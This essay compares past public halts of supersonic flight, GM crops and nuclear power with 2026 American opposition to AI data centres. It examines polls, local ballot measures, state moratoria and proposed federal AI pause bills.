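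Free Times reports that XB-1, a small test plane built by the American company Boom Supersonic, made such a "boomless" flight in February 2025. In 2026 the FAA cleared another company, Hermeus, to test a supersonic aircraft. Neither company has flown a supersonic airliner.

NASA is trying to make the boom quieter instead. Its X-59 has a very long nose that keeps the shock waves apart, so people below should hear a soft thump. The aircraft first flew in October 2025 and first went supersonic on 5 June 2026, according to Bartels's *NASA’s new supersonic plane notches key milestone* (2026). El Cronista's *NASA’s experimental X-59 aircraft has flown faster than the speed of sound* (2026) reports that it reached 1.53 times the speed of sound in September.

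NASA has yet to show that the X-59 is quiet enough. The aircraft was designed to produce a thump of 75 decibels, but El Cronista notes that the acoustic tests are still to come. The News International's *NASA’s X-59 quiet supersonic jet crosses the US from California to Florida* reports that figure as already achieved. After the tests, NASA plans to fly over towns and ask people what they think, much as the FAA did in Oklahoma City in 1964.

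The FAA still has to write rules for take-off and landing noise before airlines can use such planes. The president's order sets a June 2027 deadline for the final noise standards. Environmental and noise groups are preparing to object, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026).

The cost of the ban is hard to estimate. The FAA estimates that its proposal would save companies and the agency about $2.4 million in paperwork, but this excludes the value of the flights that never took place. That value depends on whether a supersonic airliner could have flown profitably over land, which was already in dispute in 1971.

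### GM crops: a lost case and a new kind of plant

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's halt at the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a panel found that the EU had unduly delayed its approvals and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe.

The ruling hardly changed what European farmers grew. The EU had begun approving products again in 2004, mostly for import. A trade panel can tell the EU to decide on applications, but it can't make farmers plant GM seed or supermarkets stock GM food.

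In 2015 the EU made national bans easier to defend. Until then, a government that wanted to ban an approved crop had to argue that it was dangerous, and the trade panel had found that argument weak. The new rule let countries ban the growing of a crop for other reasons, such as farm policy or land use. Nineteen countries did so, according to DTN/Progressive Farmer's *Why Does Europe Oppose GMOs?*, some for only part of their territory. The EU has not approved a new GM crop for planting since 2010.

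European farmers still grow one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize from Monsanto that the EU approved in 1998. Nearly all of it is in Spain, with a little in Portugal. Farmers in the Czech Republic and Slovakia gave it up a few years before 2021, though DTN/Progressive Farmer still listed both countries as growers that year. The total area planted peaked at almost 150,000 hectares in 2013 and has fallen since.

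European farm animals still eat large amounts of GM soya from North and South America, and shops don't have to label meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate it. Brazil, which supplied Europe with ordinary soya in the 1990s, has since mostly switched to GM varieties. This large-scale displacement matters little to someone who only wanted to avoid eating GM plants, but a great deal to someone who objected to the weedkiller sprayed on them.

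The halt seems to have cost most European farmers fairly little. A Danish farming journalist told DTN/Progressive Farmer that most of them did not suffer from not having today's GM crops, because soya, maize and cotton matter less in Europe than in America. Some farmers disagree. Rémi Dumery, who farms near Orléans, wanted access to GM seed and complained that distributors had kept most of the extra money shoppers paid for non-GM food.

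Research probably suffered more. The German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012. Devang Mehta had worked in Zurich on making cassava, a staple food for about a billion people, resistant to viruses. He left GM research partly because activism had made it a risky career. When a European laboratory doesn't develop a useful crop, the people who miss out may live in Africa, and nobody can measure their loss.

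Gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species, is the newest challenge to the halt. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the GM rules. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a separate law for them. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026), the law entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of its provisions apply only from 17 July 2028.

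The law creates two categories of plants made with "new genomic techniques" (NGTs). NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding, and the law will treat them much like ordinary plants. NGT-2 plants have more extensive changes and stay under the GM rules, which let countries ban planting.

A plant that tolerates weedkiller or produces an insecticide can't be in the first category, however few changes it has. The Monsanto soya and Novartis maize that started the conflict in 1996 had those traits, and the law leaves the restrictions on them in place. It may well deregulate the vast majority of the "new GMOs" that companies have announced, as Inf'OGM (2026), a French publication critical of GM crops, says it does.

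Supermarkets will also find food from NGT-1 plants harder to refuse than the first GM foods, because the law requires labels on the seed but not on the food.

### Germany: who paid the utilities

The owners of Austria's nuclear plant lost in court partly because they had never obtained permission to run it. The German companies, which had been running their plants for decades, did better. In December 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld the 2011 phase-out but ruled that some companies deserved compensation. The 2002 law had promised each reactor an allowance of electricity, and two companies could no longer use all of theirs. Others had invested in their reactors during the few months when the 2010 extension was in force. The court did not require compensation for the extra years the extension had granted.

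After a second ruling in 2020, the government agreed in March 2021 to pay four companies about €2.43 billion. The Swedish state company Vattenfall received the most, about €1.43 billion, and dropped an international arbitration case in which it had demanded several billion euros. The government also had to repay more than €6 billion in nuclear fuel tax, which the court had struck down in 2017. That repayment resulted from a badly designed tax rather than the phase-out, since the companies would have been owed the money even if every reactor had stayed open.

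These sums are small beside the estimated cost to the rest of the population.

### Counting the deaths from replacement power

Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what happened when Germany closed roughly half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. Comparing pollution before and after would be misleading, because wind and solar power were growing at the same time. The three economists instead had to estimate what would have happened in the same years with the reactors still running. They did this in several steps:

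1. They collected hourly data on what individual power stations produced.
2. They used machine learning to work out how each station's output responded to the demand it had to meet, fuel prices and other conditions.
3. They had the model predict output with the closures and without them. The difference showed which stations had replaced the reactors.
4. They estimated how much extra pollution those stations emitted and how many people breathed it, then used health research to convert the exposure into deaths.
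5. They put a price on the deaths and added it to the other costs, such as fuel and carbon dioxide.

The second step matters because what replaces the lost nuclear power depends on the hour. Suppose Germany needs 70 gigawatts on a winter evening, and wind and solar provide 10. With 20 gigawatts of nuclear power, other sources have to supply 40. If closures cut nuclear power to 10 gigawatts, those sources have to supply 50. The cheapest stations are already running, so the extra 10 gigawatts come from more expensive ones, often burning hard coal or gas, or from imports. On a windy night, the same closures might only reduce exports.

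Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha found that coal, gas and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. People often quote higher figures from their 2019 working paper, which estimated about 1,100 extra deaths and a cost of $12 billion a year.

Deaths make up most of the estimated cost, so halving the monetary value assigned to each death would cut the total by more than a quarter. But even at the low end of the published range, the cost each year exceeds the total compensation the government paid the companies.

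Defenders of the phase-out reply that it made room for renewable energy. This is a fair objection, because the model assumes the same amount of wind and solar power either way. If Germany would have built fewer wind turbines with the reactors still running, the model exaggerates how clean the alternative would have been. But the government set its target of 35% renewable electricity by 2020 in its energy plan of September 2010, when it was extending the reactors' lives, and kept it after Fukushima. Coal power had fallen by about half by 2023, so Germany could give up nuclear power and reduce coal together, but it could probably have reduced coal sooner with the reactors still running.

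Another objection is that the EU limits total carbon dioxide emissions from power stations, so if Germany burns more coal, it uses permits that somebody else might have used. This could reduce the climate damage but not the deaths, because soot harms people downwind whatever the limit on carbon dioxide.

The estimate also depends on which policy we compare the closures with. The 2002 law would have closed the oldest reactors over the next few years anyway, and the last in about 2021. Fukushima brought some of those closures forward, so much of the extra cost relative to that law was temporary. The cost was larger and longer-lasting compared with the 2010 extension, which would have kept some reactors running into the 2030s.

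The main benefit of the phase-out was a lower risk of an accident. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two major disasters, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one every 7,000 reactor-years. At that rate, ten reactors would have roughly a 1 in 700 chance of such a disaster each year. Avoiding that risk would be worth €3 billion a year only if a disaster cost about €2.1 trillion. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that Fukushima would cost about ¥21.5 trillion, then roughly €180 billion.

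Two disasters are too few to give a reliable accident rate, and an accident near a large German city could cost far more than Fukushima, where the wind carried much of the radioactive material out to sea. People may also reasonably pay more than the expected cost of a catastrophe to avoid it. But to justify the phase-out, these considerations would have to close a more than tenfold gap. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha concluded that policymakers would have had to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of accidents to find the phase-out worthwhile, which seems right for the years they studied. The later closures probably caused less harm from pollution, because Germany was burning much less coal by then.

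### A decision the chancellor regrets

German opinion has changed since 2011. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD in April 2023, as the last reactors were closing, 59% of respondents thought the exit was wrong. That year Germany imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in about two decades. Some of the imports came from French reactors and some from Scandinavian wind and hydroelectric power. Germany often bought this electricity because it was cheaper than running its own coal and gas plants.

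Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democrat who became chancellor in May 2025, has called Germany's exit from nuclear power a serious strategic mistake, but his government treats it as settled. His party governs with the Social Democrats, who have opposed nuclear power since 1986. Their coalition agreement supports research on nuclear fusion but contains no plan to reopen the reactors.

The companies don't want to restart the reactors either. They have been dismantling the plants, and in October 2025 RWE blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria. To restart a reactor, its owner would have to replace equipment, hire and train staff and get a new licence, and could expect the next government to reverse the policy again.

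### Law, party agreement and lost industry

The four decisions have all lasted in some form, but they have faced very different tests.

| Decision | Legal form | Hardest test so far | Where the activity went | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power in Austria | Ordinary law, then constitutional law from 1999 | Vote on a new referendum, 1985 | Coal, then partly foreign power stations | Ban in force |
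| Supersonic flight over the United States | FAA regulation | Presidential order, 2025 | Ocean routes, until Concorde retired in 2003 | Ban in force, replacement proposed |
| GM planting in the EU | Blocked approvals, then national opt-outs | Trade ruling, 2006 | Fields in North and South America | Little planting; lighter rules for many gene-edited plants from 2028 |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Ordinary law | Gas crisis, 2022 | Coal, gas and imports | No reactors running |

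The legal form of a halt explains less about how long it lasts than we might expect. Germany passed ordinary laws to phase out nuclear power in both 2002 and 2011. The first lasted eight years before a new government weakened it, while the second survived a change of government and a war with a delay of three and a half months. The main difference was party agreement. The Christian Democrats had opposed the first law but wrote the second, so the next election could not bring in a government committed to repealing it.

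In Austria in 1985, many leading politicians wanted to open the reactor, but they could not agree on how to share the blame for it. Reversing a decision usually takes a coalition, so a ban can survive for years without agreement in its favour, just because its opponents distrust one another.

A second shock helped sustain the halts in both countries. Chernobyl turned Austria's stalemate into a consensus, and Fukushima restored a German phase-out that the government had just postponed. But the supersonic ban and the halt to GM planting lasted for decades without a comparable disaster, so a halt can last without a second shock. A shock can also delay a halt, as the gas crisis of 2022 did by briefly keeping German reactors open.

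The loss of an industry may matter most after a few years. Boeing broke up its design team within weeks, Zwentendorf's engineers found other jobs, and German owners are dismantling their reactors. Each year, fewer people can restart the old project and fewer companies have a reason to lobby for it. This is the reverse of entrenchment, and it could explain why Germany's exit has outlasted the public support that produced it.

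It offers much less protection against a new form of the technology. Boom Supersonic doesn't need Boeing's old design team, and a company that edits genes doesn't need Monsanto's soya. Developers have also tried to remove part of what people objected to, by preventing the boom or avoiding genes from other species. The new rules reflect those objections, since the FAA proposal would still forbid loud booms and the EU law excludes weedkiller-resistant plants from its lighter rules. Opponents who objected to the noise may be content with that, but those who disliked supersonic travel or genetic engineering altogether will have to campaign again.

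## Opposition to AI in polls and data-centre votes

A data centre is a large building full of computers that companies use to train and run AI. People who oppose one may object to the building, to AI or to both. Similarly, some opponents of the supersonic airliner objected to its sonic boom and others to the plane itself. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local questions about data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Polls that autumn also found that most Americans were uneasy about AI itself. But elected officials can ignore polls, and a company that loses one site can look for another.

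### Majority opinion and salient opposition

A **majority opinion** is what more than half of people say when asked, and it becomes salient opposition only if they act on it. A referendum on a single question turns a majority opinion into a decision even if hardly anyone feels strongly about it, but an election does so only if the opposition is salient.

Voters can reject data centres by a landslide in a referendum without affecting who becomes governor. Suppose 1,000 people vote in a county, and 660 of them vote against new data centres in a referendum. In the election for governor on the same day, nearly all of the 660 choose a candidate for other reasons, such as prices or party loyalty. If ten people switch from one candidate to the other over data centres, the margin changes by 20 votes, or two percentage points, which matters only in a close race.

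### What people told pollsters

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. People who think AI is developing too quickly may want it slowed down, made safer or eliminated, and the question doesn't distinguish between these views.

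ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which carries ABC's report, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Respondents were evenly split, within the margin of error, on whether AI was good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally. Critics felt more strongly, with 17% calling AI extremely bad for society and only 2% of respondents calling it extremely good. Two-thirds of respondents thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. Building new data centres in the United States was opposed by 66%, and 72% opposed one in their own community.

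A third of the respondents also saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. Not all of them act on that belief, or AI would be the biggest issue in American politics.

Neither party has much of the public's trust on AI. In the ABC poll, 26% trusted the Democrats more, 19% trusted the Republicans more and 49% trusted neither. AP-NORC found 23%, 21% and 39%. Many Americans who worry about AI see no obvious party to vote for, whereas German opponents of nuclear power could vote for the Greens.

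Opposition to data centres seems to have grown quickly in 2026. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* cites Annenberg polls in which opposition rose from 49% early in the year to 61% in the summer. Surveys by different pollsters are harder to compare. Two August surveys put opposition to a local data centre at 65% and 75%, a gap almost as large as the rise Annenberg measured.

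Americans are among the people most worried about AI. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. The survey is older than the American polls and asked a different question, so it can't show whether opinion elsewhere has since moved in the same direction.

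### Did it change how people voted?

Data centres seem to have mattered a great deal in the congressional elections of 3 November. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also describes them as a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. The two results may well come from the same survey, because the firm SSRS polled tens of thousands of voters for several news outlets (NPR, *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms*, 2026).

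The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan got a very different answer. He said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" of what drove people's votes (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

Both results could be accurate. NBC asked about data centres, and a voter can call any number of issues a major factor. Buchanan asked about AI and seems to have asked people to choose one issue from a list. Someone who voted mainly because of fuel prices but also disliked data centres would count towards NBC's 56% and not towards Buchanan's 1%. Neither question shows how many people would have voted for someone else if data centres had not been an issue.

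Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* uses its authors' own August survey of 1,000 adults to look for an effect on votes. People who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. This is weak evidence that data centres won votes for the Democrats, because many Democratic candidates were campaigning against data centres by then, and people who already liked those candidates may have picked up the view from them.

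Politicians acted as if data centres could lose them their seats. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but stopped new permits for data centres during his re-election campaign. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) notes that candidates in several states blamed their defeats on their support for data-centre projects. Fear of losing voters can influence a governor, as fear of losing customers influenced European supermarkets. The evidence that the issue matters to voters is therefore fairly good for data centres but poor for AI itself.

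### Forty-one local questions

News reports give different totals for the local votes because they cover different periods. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) cites a count by Ballotpedia, an encyclopedia of American elections, of 41 measures on 3 November, 40 of which were decided in favour of limits. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's figures for the whole year, which are at least 50 measures, with 47 decided and 46 of those in favour of limits. The yearly figures include six measures decided before November, all in favour of limits, and three due in December. In one of the earlier votes, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*.

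Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports 43 wins out of 44 and doesn't name a source. The 41 measures voted on that day and the three due in December add up to 44, so the total may include votes that had not yet happened, but this is a guess. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) also gives 41. It cites *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker by the polling firm Redbud Consulting that drew partly on Ballotpedia's list, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

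Common Dreams describes all the measures as proposals to ban or pause construction, but fewer than half of Ballotpedia's 41 were.

| Kind of measure | Number | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on all data centres | 5 | All passed |
| Partial ban, for example on large data centres only | 12 | All passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | All passed |
| New conditions, such as zoning or a further public vote | 5 | All passed |
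| Permission for a particular site or agreement | 6 | All failed |
| Advisory question | 9 | Two against data centres passed, seven for them failed |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Failed |

Nine of the 41 results have no legal force, but some of the binding ones are very strict. The New Republic describes a Kansas measure that puts a ten-year ban on data centres using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day and allows only another public vote to reverse it. The industry's one success was in Harwood, but the review requirement there would have covered other developments too, so the result doesn't show that residents wanted a data centre.

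Opponents of data centres won 27 times when they needed a yes and 13 times when they needed a no, so uncertain voters' tendency to vote no to whatever is on the ballot can't explain the results. The towns were not a random sample, since a town is more likely to hold a vote if a company wants to build there or if campaigners have organised. Even so, if 72% of Americans oppose a data centre in their own community, we should expect opponents to win nearly every vote.

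### Two small cities in Ohio

Ohio had 21 of the measures. One was in Sunbury, a city of fewer than 9,000 people, where Amazon planned to start building a $2 billion data centre in 2028. The company's property tax breaks could have lasted more than 30 years. Residents campaigned for a ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of electricity, and Common Dreams reports that more than 78% of voters supported it.

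Upper Sandusky, another small Ohio city, voted on the same 25-megawatt limit, and the campaigner Angela Huffman has described how residents got it onto the ballot. After Smartland Energy proposed a $900 million data centre in 2025, residents filled public meetings until it withdrew its rezoning request. They then worked with lawyers from the group Conserve Ohio, who drafted an amendment to the city's charter. Officials first told residents they needed 155 valid signatures. Residents handed in 301 on 3 August, and officials accepted 192, but residents then learned that the charter required 212. They went out again with hours left before the deadline and handed in 50 more on 5 August. Officials accepted 37 of those, for a total of 229. In November, more than 76% of voters approved the amendment.

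So 229 people could bring about a binding vote on a project worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Hundreds of thousands of Austrian opponents of nuclear power had to wait for their government to call one. The Ohio campaigns also began before either company had started building, so no local jobs or tax income depended on the projects yet.

The limit allows data centres of 25 megawatts or less, so Amazon could still build a small one in Sunbury, or a much larger one in a town that has no ban.

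### What the states did

New York was the first state to pause new data centres. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed an executive order that stopped state permits for new data centres needing more than 50 megawatts. The pause lasts up to a year, while regulators write rules on electricity, water and other effects. The legislature had passed its own moratorium, but her office thought the bill needed more work.

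ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that New York had not attracted the biggest data centres so far. That made a pause cheap, though not free. Data Center Watch counts more than 12 gigawatts of large projects in the state, including data centres, that were seeking grid connections. (A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.)

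Maine nearly acted first, in the spring, when its legislature approved an 18-month pause on data centres of more than 20 megawatts. Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed it. She objected that it would have blocked a project in Jay, a town that had struggled since its mill closed and was counting on the project for jobs. Legislators had refused to exempt it. Maine did abolish tax incentives for data centres.

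Texas has far more planned data centres than either state. Its grid operator stopped approving large new connections for data centres in August, and its environmental regulator stopped issuing permits for them in September. On 17 November, two weeks after Governor Abbott lost re-election, the regulator resumed its reviews at his request. The pause on grid connections is still in force, pending an audit report and a meeting of the state's utility regulator in December.

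In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat Abbott, has promised a new moratorium from 19 January 2027 until the legislature passes laws to protect residents. In Ohio, Governor-elect Amy Acton supports a moratorium until data centres meet conditions such as paying all their utility costs and supplying their own energy. In Georgia, Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms wants to pause all new data-centre construction. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Republicans had long held the governorship in all three states.

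All three have promised pauses rather than permanent bans. They will need Republican votes to pass new laws, because Republicans still control the state senates in Texas and Georgia and both chambers in Ohio.

### 159 gigawatts or three

Two firms that sell data on energy projects estimated how much these pauses could affect, and their headline figures differ about fiftyfold.

The larger figure comes from Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026), which counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or already imposed a pause. Developers plan 158.6 gigawatts of data centres in those states, 41% of the national total, and more than half of that capacity is in Texas. Thomas adds that another 56.7 gigawatts are already under construction across the country and are less likely to be affected, because the promises concern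 new construction. He calls the memes that announced the end of the AI boom misleading.

The smaller figure comes from Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). It estimates that a new permit pause in Texas lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts.

The figures differ mainly because Thomas counted announced capacity, while Rystad Energy estimated how much capacity the pauses would delay. Developers have announced 300 gigawatts nationally for 2027 to 2030, but Rystad Energy expects them to build only 121. About 19 of those 121 gigawatts, or 16%, still need approval. Most projects affected by a pause would then be delayed rather than cancelled. Developers can also apply early, and Texas has given them an incentive to do so by lifting one pause two months before another may begin.

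If the pauses last a year longer, Rystad Energy expects them to delay more than 10 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. The United States would then have about 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177, and at the rate of building Rystad forecasts for those years, it would reach 177 three or four months late. Slow construction is a much bigger obstacle, since it already pushes nearly a third of the capacity expected for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

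These are forecasts, and political promises are hard to model. The effect would be far larger if a governor kept extending a pause or a legislature turned it into a ban. But the 41% is best read as the share of planned capacity in states where the rules may change, not the share about to be stopped.

Rystad Energy expects new charges for reserving grid capacity to matter more than the pauses. For contracts signed from January, Virginia will require developers to commit for 14 years and put up as much as $1.5 million per megawatt as security, so a 500-megawatt data centre could need $750 million. Such rules have support from both parties, and they restrict data centres without halting them, mainly burdening speculative projects.

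### Controlling a site and controlling a technology

**Control of a site** is the power to decide what anyone may build or run there, while **control of a technology** is the power to decide whether anyone may develop or use it at all.

In Austria in 1978, stopping a building was nearly the same as stopping the technology. Zwentendorf was the country's only nuclear power station, so when voters kept it shut, Austria had no nuclear power. A vote against a data centre can satisfy residents who dislike the building while doing almost nothing for those who fear AI. Suppose a town of 10,000 people votes against a data centre, and the company builds it 300 kilometres away. The residents avoid the building, its noise and its demand on their water supply, but they can still use the same AI model over the internet, their employers can still replace them with it, and any danger it poses to the world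 is the same as before.

Blocking enough individual sites can sometimes limit a whole technology. German protesters and courts held up reactors one at a time, which raised the cost of nuclear power and helped keep it from growing. AI companies need an enormous amount of computing, so if most places refused data centres, the companies would have to train smaller models or serve fewer customers.

But data centres are harder to stop in this way than reactors. A reactor has to be connected to the people who use its electricity, and its builder needs a site within one country's licensing system. A company can train a model almost anywhere with enough power and cooling, then serve customers on other continents. The prospect of companies building data centres abroad is real enough that, days after the elections, President Trump threatened to penalise American companies that do so. Data centres also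 run many services besides AI, so a company short of computing power could cut back on those before it cut back on training its next frontier model.

Members of Congress have introduced bills for a national moratorium on data centres. Companies could not avoid a national law by moving to another state, so it would come much closer to controlling the technology than any town can. But it would still regulate buildings, and companies could train more capable models in the data centres that already exist.

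### Bills, water, noise and AI itself

In the August survey, people who opposed data centres explained why in their own words. The most common concern was the environment, including water, at 28%. Another 15% mentioned their quality of life, for example noise, and 10% mentioned higher utility bills. Only 13% said they distrusted AI or its industry, so local and environmental complaints outnumbered complaints about AI by about four to one.

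However, the reasons people give may not be why they object. Someone who feels uneasy about AI may mention water at a public meeting because a planning board can do something about water. Buchanan heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the buildings would be used to watch them. CBS News also found that views on data centres were connected to views on AI.

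The ABC poll suggests that local nuisances, such as noise or an ugly building, explain only a small part of the opposition to data centres. In the poll, 72% opposed a data centre in their own community and 66% opposed new ones anywhere in the country. The gap would probably be larger if people objected mainly to nuisance, because many would then accept a data centre elsewhere. City dwellers are much less likely than rural people to get a data centre next door, but 69% of them opposed one in their community, compared with 78% of rural people.

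But the rest isn't necessarily fear of AI. A data centre can raise electricity bills for everyone on the same grid, and people can worry about another region's water. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans had become more concerned over the past year about AI's effects on the environment. The age differences are slightly better evidence that fear of AI plays a part. People under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society, and 80% of them opposed a local data centre, compared with 69% of people over 64. Property values can't explain this pattern, because older people are more likely to own a home whose value a data centre might reduce. Young people's greater concern about the environment might explain it, though.

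Most plausibly, unease about AI makes people readier to believe the worst about data centres, while concerns about bills and water give them a reason to object that officials can act on. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, had a similar impression. The voters he met felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any one thing that AI was doing.

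Companies can remove some of the grievances against data centres by paying for grid upgrades, supplying their own power and using less water. Aircraft designers are similarly trying to remove the sonic boom. Most of the winning candidates campaigned on making data centres pay their costs. If such measures satisfy most opponents, those who fear AI itself will lose many of their allies.

### Amsterdam and Dublin

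Two European cities limited data centres several years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Their officials were worried about land and electricity, so we can't use these cases to judge how long fear of AI lasts, but they are some evidence of what happens to data centres when a city limits them.

In July 2019 Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centres. A year later both allowed them again, but only in designated areas and with limits on their growth. Most of the American governors say they want the same thing, a short moratorium that leads to lasting restrictions.

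The dispute also spread to Zeewolde, about 50 kilometres east of Amsterdam, where the town council approved a very large Meta data centre in December 2021. Three months later a local party that opposed the project came first in the council elections, and Meta dropped the project that year. The national government meanwhile paused permits for the largest data centres, and later confined them to two areas in the north of the country. Meta's project was much larger than most of Amsterdam's data centres, so we can't assume that the city's pause drove it to Zeewolde. But the Dutch case suggests that local refusals can lead to national rules if companies keep proposing data centres where residents don't want them.

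In Dublin, the grid operator, EirGrid, in effect stopped accepting new data centres around the end of 2021 because it feared that the grid could not supply them. It expected not to resume until 2028. But existing contracts remained valid, and companies kept connecting and expanding the data centres they had already arranged. Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. Some developers looked for sites outside Dublin or planned to generate their own power from gas, as the developers of about half the planned capacity in Texas now intend to do.

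The de facto moratorium also ended before 2028. In December 2025 Ireland's energy regulator allowed new data centres that provide enough generators or batteries to cover their own demand.

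## Which conditions hold for AI

Limits on data centres may slow AI companies down, but some campaigners want to stop AI itself, and they cite earlier cases as proof that the public can do it. Their argument is an analogy:

1. Public opposition helped to stop four technologies when certain conditions held.
2. AI meets enough of those conditions.
3. So public opposition could stop AI.

None of the six conditions guaranteed success in the earlier cases, and nobody knows how many are "enough" for a movement to succeed or whether some matter more than others. The conclusion that opposition could stop AI is also weak, since something possible may still be very unlikely. But we can ask whether AI looks more like the technologies that opposition stopped or the ones it didn't, and the answer depends on what stopping AI would involve.

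### Three meanings of "stop"

Some campaigners want companies to stop training frontier models more capable than today's. That would be a halt, as with the American supersonic airliner, and people could keep using existing models. A government could instead limit particular uses, for example by forbidding companies to screen job applicants with AI. The most drastic step would be a reversal, in which systems already in use are withdrawn. Germany's reversal on nuclear power took more than twenty years from the first agreement with the power companies to the last plant closure.

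A bill in Congress contains elements of all three. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced it in September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the bill would forbid anyone to train or modify an advanced model until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. It would also permanently ban "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people in most mental tasks or could destroy or disempower humanity. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) adds that companies would need approval to release advanced models, and that the department could order them to disconnect or disable dangerous ones.

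### Who could decide to stop AI

Opponents of the SST only had to stop Congress from approving its next round of funding. AI companies pay for their own training runs, so their opponents need a ban. The Sanders–Casar bill, which would impose one, is still in committee and will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027.

Democrats will then control both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause on advanced AI to top their agenda on the first day. But Donald Trump is president until January 2029, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models. Most of the proposals that AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes would regulate AI rather than stop it, for example by requiring independent evaluations or a "kill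 switch". Legislators have not agreed on which to pass.

If Congress passed a ban on training, officials could probably enforce it, at least for now. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that at several stages of the supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work, and that training takes a lot of expensive computing power, which is easy to track. The Sanders–Casar bill covers models whose training takes at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years for that, whereas 10,000 such chips would need about 12 days. A company can't easily hide 10,000 chips, but it might be able to hide what they are doing, because a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, as AI Impacts noted in an earlier post.

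A court could also provide a decision point. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, links to a story about a lawsuit to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI. But German courts began to rule against reactors only after the political parties had started to disagree about them, so judges may be reluctant to rule against AI before parties disagree about it.

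European supermarkets kept GM soya from shoppers without waiting for a law, but AI companies can reach their users directly over the internet. The nearest equivalents to the supermarkets are the chip makers and cloud companies that AI developers depend on. A supermarket lost very little by switching to non-GM soya, while a chip maker that refused to supply AI developers would lose some of its best customers.

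Limits on particular uses have many more decision points, because states can impose them too, and several have begun to pass AI laws.

### Voters and money

Voters have clearly acted on their opposition to data centres. The evidence that they act on their unease about AI itself is much weaker.

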